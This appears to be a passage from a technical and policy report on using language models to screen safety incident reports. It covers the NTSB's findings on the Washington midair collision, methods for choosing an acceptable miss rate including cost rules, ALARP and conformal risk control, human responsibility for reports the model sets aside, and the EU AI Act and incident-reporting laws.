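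Whether an accident counts as a miss depends on what the tool was supposed to find. In March 2026, a plane hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing two pilots. According to Politico's investigation, Foundry could not have prevented this, because it looks for recurring patterns and does not predict single events with several causes. That limit is legitimate, but if an organisation decides only after each accident whether its tool should have given a warning, the tool will rarely appear to have missed anything. The organisation should write down beforehand which hazards it expects the tool to find.

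It could then test the tool on hazards that investigators have already confirmed. Testers would give the tool only the data that existed before each discovery and count how many of the hazards it flags. They would also have to count its other flags, because a tool that flags every airport would include every dangerous one. The test should use hazards that the developers did not know about when they built the tool. Even then, it would measure recall only on hazards that somebody eventually found.

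### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a charted route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway. The NTSB found that several sets of records had contained evidence of the danger.

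| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
| Automatic proximity data | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| Cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
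| Radar tracks from two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |

The total behind the second row is 15,214 encounters during 944,179 commercial operations, or about one for every 62 operations (Michigan Public, 2025). The pilots' reports averaged about 18 a year, while the radar tracks showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on the two routes alone. A language model that read all of those reports would still have missed most of the close encounters, because they were not in the reports.

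The FAA had not used the radar tracks to monitor close encounters, and its joint programme with industry did not actively monitor the proximity data. The airline whose jet crashed had no access to either source. The Army did not take part in the joint programme, and its brigade safety manager said nobody had filed a report of a near midair collision.

An automatic system for detecting risky events produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that period. Homendy says the reviews were subjective and focused largely on compliance with the rules. Because the rules allowed pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, a dangerous encounter could still comply with them. Some of the 874 reports may have had nothing to do with helicopters,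 so the figure does not show how many real hazards the reviewers dismissed.

Controllers at the airport had also identified the hazard. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled being told little about why the FAA did not adopt it. The group also asked the agency to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for movements on the ground.

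The NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had been made aware of the risk but had failed to recognise and reduce it. Bedford told senators that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action". More flags would probably have changed little if they had gone to the same reviewers and managers. Under the formula for combined recall, if reviewers dismiss every correct flag about one kind of hazard, raising the model's recall on that hazard does not raise the combined recall.

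Whoever receives a flag needs to judge how dangerous the event was, as well as whether anyone broke a rule, and needs a way to get a route or procedure changed. The people involved in the event also need to hear about it. Helicopter operators near Washington were largely unaware that their aircraft were triggering alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify those involved promptly, define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events.

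How a warning looks and sounds also matters. The control tower's conflict alert sounded before the collision, and the controller responded about six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Controllers at the airport often heard these alerts, which looked and sounded the same however severe the danger was. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance. The investigation did not establish that false alarms delayed this controller, but the NTSB recommended alerts that show how severe a conflict is. Triage software that marks every report only as "flagged" also fails to show severity.

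Some evidence suggests that acting on the data helped. OPSGROUP's *The Dangers of Mixed Traffic* relays an FAA claim that close encounters fell by 30% in three weeks after controllers began separating helicopters and airplanes more actively and giving pilots better traffic information. Over such a short period, changes in traffic or weather could explain part of the fall.

The NTSB's account of the Washington collision does not describe a language model screening the reports, so the case cannot show how well one would have done. Much of the evidence was numerical, and the case is well known only because the accident happened. The NTSB's counts for Washington also do not show how many other airports had similar numbers of close encounters without a collision.

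A language model might well have set the pilots' reports aside. Each described an encounter that ended safely, so a model that judged reports by actual harm would have rated it minor. A model trained on the FAA reviewers' decisions could have done worse. None of the 874 events was labelled "near midair collision", so the model could have agreed with the reviewers every time without ever flagging the hazard.

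Researchers could mix the 85 reports with ordinary ones and count how many of the 85 a current model flags. They would first have to remove the airport's name and other identifying details, because recent models have probably learned about the collision from their training data.

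## How to set an acceptable miss rate

A screen that misses 10% of serious reports is a large gain for a hospital whose specialists have time to read only half of their reports, but may be a loss for one whose specialists read every report carefully. An organisation can judge its screen against what staff achieve now, the staff time needed to read more reports, the British legal test of reasonable practicability, or a fixed target. It can also decide that some hazards are too dangerous to leave to a model.

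### No worse than current screening

The simplest standard is that the model should miss no more hazards than staff do. To apply it, an organisation has to know how many hazards staff miss, and few organisations do. The manual review of coroners' reports missed at least a quarter of the child suicides, and researchers discovered this only when they ran a model on the same reports.

In the earlier example, the model finds 90 of the 100 serious reports, a person finds 80, and their misses are unrelated. Even if experts labelled all 10,000 reports from the full year, the 95% interval for the difference in recall would run from about 0 to 20 percentage points, which is barely enough to show that the model is better.

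Requiring a model only to match current staff performance can be far too lenient. If staff leave half the reports unread, this standard would allow a miss rate of 50%. A model could also match staff overall but miss every report about one type of infusion pump. It is therefore best to treat staff performance as a minimum and to check separately that the model meets it for each important kind of hazard.

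### Lowest expected cost

A manager could instead choose the threshold that minimises total cost, counting both the time spent reading and the harm from missed hazards. Let p be the probability that a report is serious, c the cost of reading it, and L the loss that reading it would avert if it is serious. Reading costs c whatever the report contains, and averts pL on average. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, or

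p > c / L.

This is a special case of a rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives for any two mistakes that do different amounts of harm. Harm can be measured in money, time or illness, as long as the unit is the same throughout.

Suppose one missed hazard in 20 leads to an accident, an accident costs $2 million, and a reader would always recognise the hazard and get it fixed. L, the average loss prevented by reading a serious report, is then $100,000. If reading a report costs $50, staff should read any report with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being serious. If readers would recognise only half the hazards, L falls to $50,000 and the cut-off rises to 1 in 1,000.

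Reading all 9,500 set-aside reports at $50 each would cost $475,000, or $47,500 per hazard if the reader found all ten. Reading them all is better than reading none if L is $100,000, but not if L is $20,000. Staff could also read only some of them. In the earlier example, the 500 set-aside reports that scored near the threshold contained eight of the ten hazards.

| Set-aside reports | Cost of reading | Hazards | Cost per hazard |
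|---|---|---|---|
| 500 near the threshold | $25,000 | 8 | $3,125 |
| The other 9,000 | $450,000 | 2 | $225,000 |
| All 9,500 | $475,000 | 10 | $47,500 |

With L at $100,000, reading everything averts $1 million in losses for $475,000, a net gain of $525,000. Reading only the 500 reports averts $800,000 for $25,000, a net gain of $775,000. Under the cost rule, lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile even when L is only $20,000, but reading the other 9,000 reports is worthwhile only if L exceeds $225,000.

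The rule assumes that a model's scores are accurate probabilities, which they may not be. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding a suitable threshold by testing. Scores also need correcting if severe reports were more common in the training data than in the reports being triaged. Suppose a model trained only on the reports that reached the Canadian committee, 39% of them severe, gives a report a 50% chance of being severe. If the report comes from the full set that staff submit, of which 1% are severe, Elkan's correction reduces that chance to about 1.6%. The correction assumes that severe reports have similar characteristics in both sets, and that non-severe reports do too. This is doubtful for the non-severe reports, because specialists had already picked out the committee's as worrying.

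The strongest objection is that nobody can reliably price a rare catastrophe. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published an official value for avoiding one statistical death. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, put this at about £1.65 million in 2008. But L also depends on how often a missed hazard leads to disaster, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also withdrawn, warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

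Suppose a gas explosion would cost $500 million, and the chance that an ignored note about a broken detector leads to one is about 1 in 10,000. L is then $50,000, and an organisation following the rule would leave the other 9,000 reports unread. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, L is $500,000 and it would read them all. An organisation that cannot tell which chance is right has no basis for using the rule to ignore that hazard.

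### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more than a balance of costs and benefits. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

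UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, expresses this as a ratio. An employer can reject a measure only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a disproportion factor, D. For incident reports, the cost rule becomes

p > c / (D × L).

A larger D therefore means reading more reports. No court has fixed D, but HSE's nuclear inspectors use rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With L at $100,000, the organisation would have to spend up to $200,000 per hazard if D is 2 and $300,000 if D is 3. Finding a hazard among the 9,000 lower-scoring reports costs $225,000, so the organisation could leave those reports unread if D is 2 but not if D is 3.

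HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, and it expects employers to test how far the result depends on their assumptions. Its major-hazard guidance called for precaution when serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too uncertain for a cost calculation to rule a measure out. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from Britain's nuclear regulator ONR, describes the test as mainly qualitative. The employer has to explain what more it could do and why it should not do it, and its ability to pay is irrelevant.

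Regulators usually start with recognised good practice, and an employer who departs from it must show that the alternative is at least as effective. This matters when a company stops reading every report and starts filtering them. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) rejects "reverse ALARP", the argument that restoring an existing safeguard would cost too much for the benefit it brings. A company that stops reading reports because few are serious is making a similar argument.

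But HSE also lets employers relax a standard they voluntarily set above the legal requirement. So the case for a filter depends on whether reading every report counts as good practice in that industry or an optional extra. If staff were never able to read every report, the filter may improve on what they did before.

### Fixed targets and categories that a person always reads

Engineers often give a safety device a fixed target, such as failing at most once in 100 times it is needed. They can derive the target from the number of accidents they are prepared to tolerate. For triage, if 100 serious reports arrive each year and one missed hazard in 20 leads to an accident, a limit of one such accident every ten years allows two misses a year. That requires a recall of 98%.

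This target would be very hard to verify or meet. To show a recall of at least 98% with 95% confidence, a model would have to flag 149 out of 149 serious reports, and that many take about 18 months to arrive. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 5% of correct flags, the system could not meet the target even if the model flagged every hazard.

A screen with 90% recall cannot be the only safeguard against an accident. The same is true of aircraft inspections, which Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares with the US requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An inspection that finds nine cracks in ten reduces the risk by a factor of only ten, so other safeguards have to provide most of the protection.

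For some hazards, an organisation may want to tolerate no misses. No test can show that a model meets this standard. Even if the model flags all 1,000 hazards in a test of 1,000, by the rule of three its miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The organisation can instead require a person to read every report in certain categories. It should identify those reports from form fields, equipment numbers and broad word lists, because a model that assigned the categories could cause the misses the rule is meant to prevent. The person may still overlook a hazard, so the rule guarantees only that someone reads each of these reports.

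### How inspection engineers state detection ability

Engineers who inspect parts for cracks have worked on a similar problem for decades. They measure probability of detection (POD), the share of cracks of a given size that an inspection finds. Inspectors examine specimens with known cracks, and analysts fit a curve that shows how POD rises with crack size.

The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) uses a90 for the crack size at which the probability of detection (POD) reaches 90%. The best estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, so engineers usually quote a larger size, a90/95, which will exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. The purpose is to learn the largest crack that the inspection can miss.

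The handbook's rules for a fair test carry over to incident reports fairly well.

| Crack inspection | Equivalent for incident reports |
|---|---|
| At least 60 cracks of varied size, if the result is only hit or miss | At least 60 serious reports of varied severity |
| At least three times as many sound sites as cracked ones | At least 180 harmless reports |
| Specimens that inspectors do not already know | Reports that nobody used to train or adjust the model |
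| Inspectors drawn at random, not only the best one | Reviewers drawn from every shift and site |
| A new test after any change to the process | A new test after a change of model, instructions or form |

Crack size is harder to replace. A larger crack usually gives a stronger signal, although ASTM (2021), a standards body, cautions that detecting one size does not guarantee finding a larger flaw. A hazard's severity is much less closely linked to how easily a reader can see it. A report about a bruise may be long and alarming, while a potential explosion may appear only in two dull lines about a gas detector. The handbook requires a measure of size for which similar values produce similar equipment responses, and severity alone does not meet that condition.

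A severity-graded test would therefore need two scales, one for the harm that could follow if nobody acted and one for how plainly the report describes the danger. Experts would have to apply both consistently, and the radiation oncology staff in the earlier study did not grade severity consistently. With consistent grades, the organisation could say, for example, that its screen flags at least 90% of plainly described, potentially fatal hazards, with 95% confidence.

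To support that statement for a single combination of grades, the model would have to flag all 29 of 29 test reports, the same number of flawed specimens NASA requires in one of its standard tests. If the model missed one report, the test would need 46 reports, with the other 45 flagged. Three grades on each scale give nine combinations, which would require at least 261 serious reports. Fitting a curve across the grades could reduce that number.

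Pooling all results into one figure is risky. In one example from the handbook, analysts combined results from four engine disks, and the average curve did not represent any of them. Averaging across people has the same weakness. Prosser (2023) describes a newer NASA requirement to test at least ten representative inspectors and report a crack size at which 90% of inspectors would reach the 90/95 standard. An organisation could apply this idea to reviewers, because they, as well as the model, affect which hazards get attention.

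### Conformal risk control

Once an organisation has chosen a limit on the miss rate, it needs a score threshold that meets that limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to set this threshold for any model that produces a score. Applying the method to incident reports takes four steps.

1. Experts collect n serious reports that the model has not trained on.
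2. The model scores each report.
3. For each possible threshold, staff count k, the number of these serious reports that score below it.
4. Staff choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than the chosen limit, α.

The general formula is

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the average loss on the labelled cases and B is the largest possible loss. In hazard screening, a missed report has a loss of 1 and a flagged one has a loss of 0. R is therefore k/n and B is 1, which gives the rule in step 4.

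The extra 1 counts the next serious report as a miss in advance. If that report comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, so the expected miss rate stays at or below α.

Suppose experts have 19 serious reports and want to miss no more than 10%.

| Threshold | Serious reports below it (k) | (k + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 30% |
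| 0.30 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5% |

They would choose a threshold of 0.20. For a limit of 5%, they would choose 0.05. A limit of 2% needs at least 49 serious reports, so no threshold would qualify and the organisation would have to flag every report.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the missed share of each polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%. The correction for sample size shrinks quickly as the sample grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) notes that with a moderately large sample, the chosen threshold is often close to the one an ordinary analysis would give.

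The guarantee applies to the average miss rate, so the rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. With 99 serious reports and a limit of 5%, the method allows four of them to score below the threshold. There is a 44% chance that the true miss rate at that threshold exceeds 5%, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 9%. An organisation that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the 5% limit could allow only one of the 99 reports to score below that threshold.

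The method also requires that lowering the threshold never turns a flagged report into a missed one. This holds if each report's score stays fixed, but not if someone rewords the model's instructions until the model seems cautious enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the miss rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

The labelled reports must also include hazards that are hard for the model to detect. If staff calibrate on hazards that a previous version of the model flagged, they repeat the verification bias described earlier and set the threshold too high. Reading a random sample of reports avoids this, but at a prevalence of 1%, staff would have to read about 9,900 reports to find 99 serious ones.

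If a model cannot tell some hazards from harmless reports, no threshold will catch those hazards without also flagging many harmless reports. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that a model whose underlying error rate exceeds the limit can meet that limit only by abstaining heavily. Suppose a tenth of serious reports omit the decisive fact and score no higher than ordinary reports. Even if the screen caught every other serious report, it would have to catch half of that tenth to reach 95% recall, which would mean flagging about half of all reports.

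### What the guarantee does not cover

Conformal risk control can limit the misses among serious reports if experts calibrate it on those reports alone. Conformal prediction, the related method used in the study of Service Difficulty Reports, gives each report a set of possible codes. It limits how often that set lacks the right code on average across all reports, but not among serious reports specifically.

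Even then, the limit applies to serious reports as a whole, and the miss rate for one kind may far exceed it. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure in two collections of intensive care records. With separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived, the prediction sets included death for 0% of the patients in one collection who died despite a low-risk rating from the model, and 1.5% in the other. Setting thresholds for each combination of risk group and outcome raised these figures to 92% and 89%. In triage, near misses that look trivial could be overlooked in the same way, and they may need their own threshold.

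The guarantee also fails when new reports differ from the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of the serious reports used for calibration are plainly worded and 10% are vague. If the screen misses 2% of the plain reports and 32% of the vague ones, the overall miss rate is 5%. If a new reporting app then leads staff to write shorter notes, so that half of the serious reports are vague, the miss rate rises to 17% with the same model and threshold.

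Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper bound on the miss rate under such changes. The bound is α plus the sum of the total variation distances between each labelled case's distribution and the new case's. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With 99 labelled reports and a distance of only 0.01 for each, the bound rises by 0.99 and no longer rules out any miss rate. The actual miss rate might rise very little, but the method can't guarantee that.

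Prediction sets can miss the right answer far more often than intended. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patients from a different hospital population, the sets contained it only 22% to 25% of the time.

Weighting the labelled cases to resemble the new ones can help if only the mix of reports changes, but it may not if the same text takes on a new meaning, for instance when "alarm inhibited" starts to describe a routine test. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) therefore recalibrates on labelled local scans. Recalibration requires enough local cases, and *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) treats their number as the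 practical question to answer before a system releases patients from review.

A threshold can also let through more false alarms than planned. In the running example, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 99 reports a year. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal methods to the false-alarm rate. With a target of 1%, other ways of setting the threshold were off by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, while the conformal method stayed within the target.

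### A worked policy

The organisation in the running example could combine these methods. The figures below are invented, and each organisation would have to measure its own.

Specialists list conditions that can cause a disaster even when the report sounds minor, and a person always reads reports in these categories. Examples from the three invented reports at the start include medicines stored at the wrong temperature, tools past their calibration date, and gas detectors out of service. Form fields and word lists flag 600 reports a year, 20 of them serious. The list covers only dangers that someone has thought of, so the policy also needs a way to catch the rest.

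The other 9,400 reports include 80 serious ones. Staff set a threshold for these reports by conformal risk control with a limit of 5%, using labelled reports from outside the listed categories. The threshold flags 1,100 reports, 73 of them serious.

The model abstains and passes a report to a person if a decisive fact is missing, the software fails to process the text, or the report concerns equipment absent from the labelled set. This adds 300 reports to human review, three of them serious. They count as flagged in calibration and testing.

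The model sets aside 8,000 reports, four of which describe serious hazards. The sampling budget lets experts read 60 of these reports at random each week, or 3,120 a year, and they find one or two of the four hazards on average.

People would read 5,120 reports a year instead of 10,000, which would save $244,000 at $50 a report. More than half of the reports they read would come from the sample, so checking the screen would take more work than reviewing the reports it flags. On average, 2.4 serious reports a year would remain unread. Reviewers who overlook 5% of the serious reports they see would miss about five more a year.

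Reading all the remaining reports would cost about $100,000 for each hazard found. If L is also $100,000, reading them and leaving them unread are equally good under the cost rule. A British employer with a disproportion factor of 3 would have to read more, starting with the highest-scoring unread reports.

Before the screening system goes live, whoever signs the policy sets how many missed hazards must be found in a year's sample before the system is suspended. The table shows how often the sample would reach a limit of three or four misses, assuming the experts recognise every hazard in the reports they read.

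| True miss rate outside the listed categories | Hazards set aside per year | Chance of finding three or more | Chance of finding four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 21% | 7% |
| 10% | 8 | 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 16 | 95% | 87% |
| 30% | 24 | over 99% | 98% |

A limit of four misses would rarely stop a screen that is working as planned, and would usually stop one that misses a fifth of the hazards. But it would probably not stop one whose miss rate had doubled to 10%. A limit of three would be more likely to stop that screen, but would also stop one that is working as planned about one year in five. If a false stop only means some extra reading, three is the better choice.

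Staff should suspend the system without waiting for the count if investigators trace an accident to a set-aside report, or if no person read a report in a listed category. They should also suspend it for a new model, new instructions or a new form until they have recalibrated the threshold. Staff who recalibrate repeatedly as labels arrive need a method designed for this, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

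During a suspension, people read every report. That is about 192 a week, compared with 98 under the policy, so the organisation needs trained readers who can take on another 94 at short notice. If it has already cut those jobs, managers will be under strong pressure to keep the screen running after it has reached its limit.

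## How people can remain responsible for what the model sets aside

Under the worked policy, nobody reads 4,880 of the year's 10,000 reports, and on average two or three of those describe serious hazards. If one of these hazards causes an accident, blaming the reviewers would be unfair, because they never saw the report. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have affected it and knew, or should have known, what was at stake.

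An organisation can keep people responsible for the reports a model sets aside in two ways. It can have a person read every report, so that someone can answer for each one. Or it can make people answer for the decisions that left reports unread, which are the choice of threshold, the size of the random sample and the number of staff. Those people never saw the unread reports, but they could have changed the chances of each being read. If nobody measured the miss rate, they cannot easily plead ignorance, because measuring it was part of their job.

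### Control, blame and oversight

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. To prevent such gaps in autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and similar systems, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

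An organisation can test a triage model for tracking by changing a fact that matters to safety staff and checking whether the model's decision changes. For example, testers could add to the nurse's report of spoiled medicine that the faulty fridge is still in use. A model trained on labels of actual harm might give the report the same score. Tracing requires someone who knows the model's miss rate. A manager who accepts a supplier's default threshold without asking about the miss rate is easy to identify but does not understand what the filter does.

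The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count. Safety staff may want a cautious filter while the finance department wants fewer flags, and a threshold set to please either group would respond to somebody's reasons. The organisation still has to decide which reasons should prevail.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, even when they had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In triage, the blame would likely fall on the reviewer on duty and the mechanic whose note was too short.

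A few famous accidents can show that operators are sometimes blamed unfairly, but not how often. Some operators do deserve part of the blame. A reviewer who dismisses a clear warning after three seconds has made a mistake, unless the workload allowed only three seconds per report. The organisation can make unfair blame less likely by recording, before any accident, what each person controls.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable. The experiments on complacency described earlier support the first point. Filtering adds another problem, because a rule that a person must review every flagged report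 sounds reassuring but does not cover the reports that the model sets aside.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. Much of the evidence behind this proposal concerns people who check individual decisions. Someone who adjusts a threshold after seeing a measured miss rate has a different task, and may do it better. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, counts adjusting the risk settings as part of the basic meaning of human oversight. But a manager can also grow complacent after months of samples with no missed hazards, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. One simple test is whether the manager has ever changed the threshold in response to a sample.

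### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. Overseers of a triage filter can do little with this last power unless they can search the reports it sets aside and find the decisions that need reversing.

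The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Deployers must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for triage, since a missed hazard may take a year to cause an accident.

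*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. In triage, a supplier can warn reviewers about overreliance, but only the employer can give them more time.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems introduced before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Organisations therefore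 have no official standard yet for adequate oversight.

Most report triage will probably fall outside the high-risk class even after the rules apply. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity. But the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because existing safety systems work independently of it. They also exclude a tool that warns grid operators of likely outages as one precaution among several. They do include a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, because its failure could leave a possible collapse undetected.

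A gas company's filter resembles the pipeline tool if staff still read every report, but is closer to the bridge system if nobody else would notice a danger described in a set-aside report. The supplier's description also matters because, under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the supplier, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A tool sold as a hazard detector is therefore more likely to qualify than one sold as a way to save time. But suppliers cannot avoid the rules through wording alone, because a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The examples are not final, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

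Articles 14 and 26 of the Act would not apply directly to a triage tool in aviation, even if it counted as a safety component of an aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In healthcare, Annex III covers software that triages emergency patients, which is different from software that sorts reports about past incidents.

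A hospital or airline could still bring its tool into the high-risk class by using it to monitor or evaluate staff, a use that Annex III lists under employment. At present, the main duty in the Act that covers ordinary report triage requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level.

### Duties to assess and follow up reports

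Laws on incident reporting matter more for now. Most contain little or nothing about how an organisation should read its reports, but they require it to act on certain events. The table covers four of them. Its last two columns are interpretations of the legal texts, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| Law | Main duty | Is a wrongly set-aside report a breach? | Whose breach |
|---|---|---|---|
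| EU Regulation 376/2014, aviation | Report listed occurrences to the authority within 72 hours; analyse reports for hazards and act on them | Yes, if the authority does not receive a listed occurrence in time; otherwise it depends on the quality of the analysis | The organisation |
| US safety management rules, 14 CFR Part 5, aviation | Run a confidential reporting system and analyse its data | Probably not on its own, but an inadequate process could be | The airline or other company covered |
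| US process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, chemical and gas plants | Start investigating within 48 hours any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release | Yes, if the report describes such an incident and nobody investigates | The employer |
| Minnesota's adverse event law, hospitals | Report listed events within 15 working days of discovery | Yes, if the hospital misses the deadline | The hospital |

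These laws treat missed hazards differently. The American aviation rules mainly require a working process, so an airline could miss one hazard and still comply if its process was sound. The process safety standard applies to each incident, so a recall of 95% would be no defence for an incident that the filter missed. It also requires employers to correct faulty equipment, including sensors and alarms, so a plant that set aside a note about a dead gas detector could breach the standard before any leak occurred.

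Several of the deadlines depend on when an organisation becomes aware of an event. Regulators have good reason to reject any claim that a hospital discovered an event only when a person opened the report, because accepting it would reward hospitals for leaving reports unread. The nurse who filed the report already knew about the event, and the hospital had chosen to have software receive the report.

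In all four cases, the organisation would normally be in breach, not the reviewer. The American aviation rules also require each company to name an accountable executive, who controls its money and staff and remains ultimately responsible for its safety performance. These rules help to determine whom a regulator can penalise, but not which decision inside the organisation let the hazard through.

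### Six conditions and a missed report

Suppose an airline's maintenance shop receives 200 reports a week, and one week they include the two-line note about a torque wrench past its calibration date. The airline has no list of reports that a person must always read. A year earlier, its two analysts could not keep up with 80 flagged reports a week, so the safety manager raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, which halved the number of flags to about 40. The note scores 0.14, so the filter sets it aside with about 160 others. The analysts read a random 10 of the reports set aside, but the note is not among them. Five weeks later, a wheel comes off an aircraft as it taxis.

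"Meaningful" control is too vague to check, but an organisation can check six conditions that make it more likely.

| Condition | How to check it | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Ask an analyst to retrieve a set-aside report, lower the threshold and stop the filter | Analysts could retrieve reports but not change the threshold |
| Time per report | Compare the time available with the time experts take in a trial | 12 minutes available, 10 needed |
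| Access to the original text | Open the full report and related records, not just a summary | Full text available, but not the records of who used each tool |
| Knowledge of measured recall | Ask the person in charge for the latest figure and its range | Nobody had measured it |
| A named owner of the threshold | Look for a name, date and reason beside the current setting | The manager made the change without signing for it |
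| A record of every set-aside decision | Pick an old report and find its score, threshold and model version | The airline deleted scores after six months |

The airline met the condition on time only because the higher threshold had cut the analysts' workload. With 80 flagged reports and a sample of 10, they had under seven minutes for each report. This makes the safety manager's decision understandable, but it also shows that giving reviewers good working conditions can leave more reports unreviewed.

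The mechanic could have named the aircraft, but the form had no question about it, and a mechanic who had just found the wrench may not have known where it had been. The mechanic noticed the problem and reported it, so faulting the wording of the note would make the mechanic the crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's failure. The analysts reviewing flagged reports could not have acted on one they never received.

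The random sample had only a 6% chance of including this note. More seriously, it did not reveal a pattern. Suppose the filter had already set aside eight similar notes during the year. A sample of 10 notes a week would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 98% for a sample of 60. With the larger sample, the analysts could have warned the manager before the accident, provided they recognised the danger.

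The safety manager had more control. At the old threshold, the model would have flagged the note, although a busy reviewer might still have dismissed it. The manager could also have asked for a recall estimate before changing the threshold. But keeping the old threshold and reading 60 set-aside reports would have taken about 23 hours a week, and the analysts had 10. Much of the responsibility moves to an executive if the manager asked for another part-time analyst and the executive refused, but it stays with the manager if the manager never asked.

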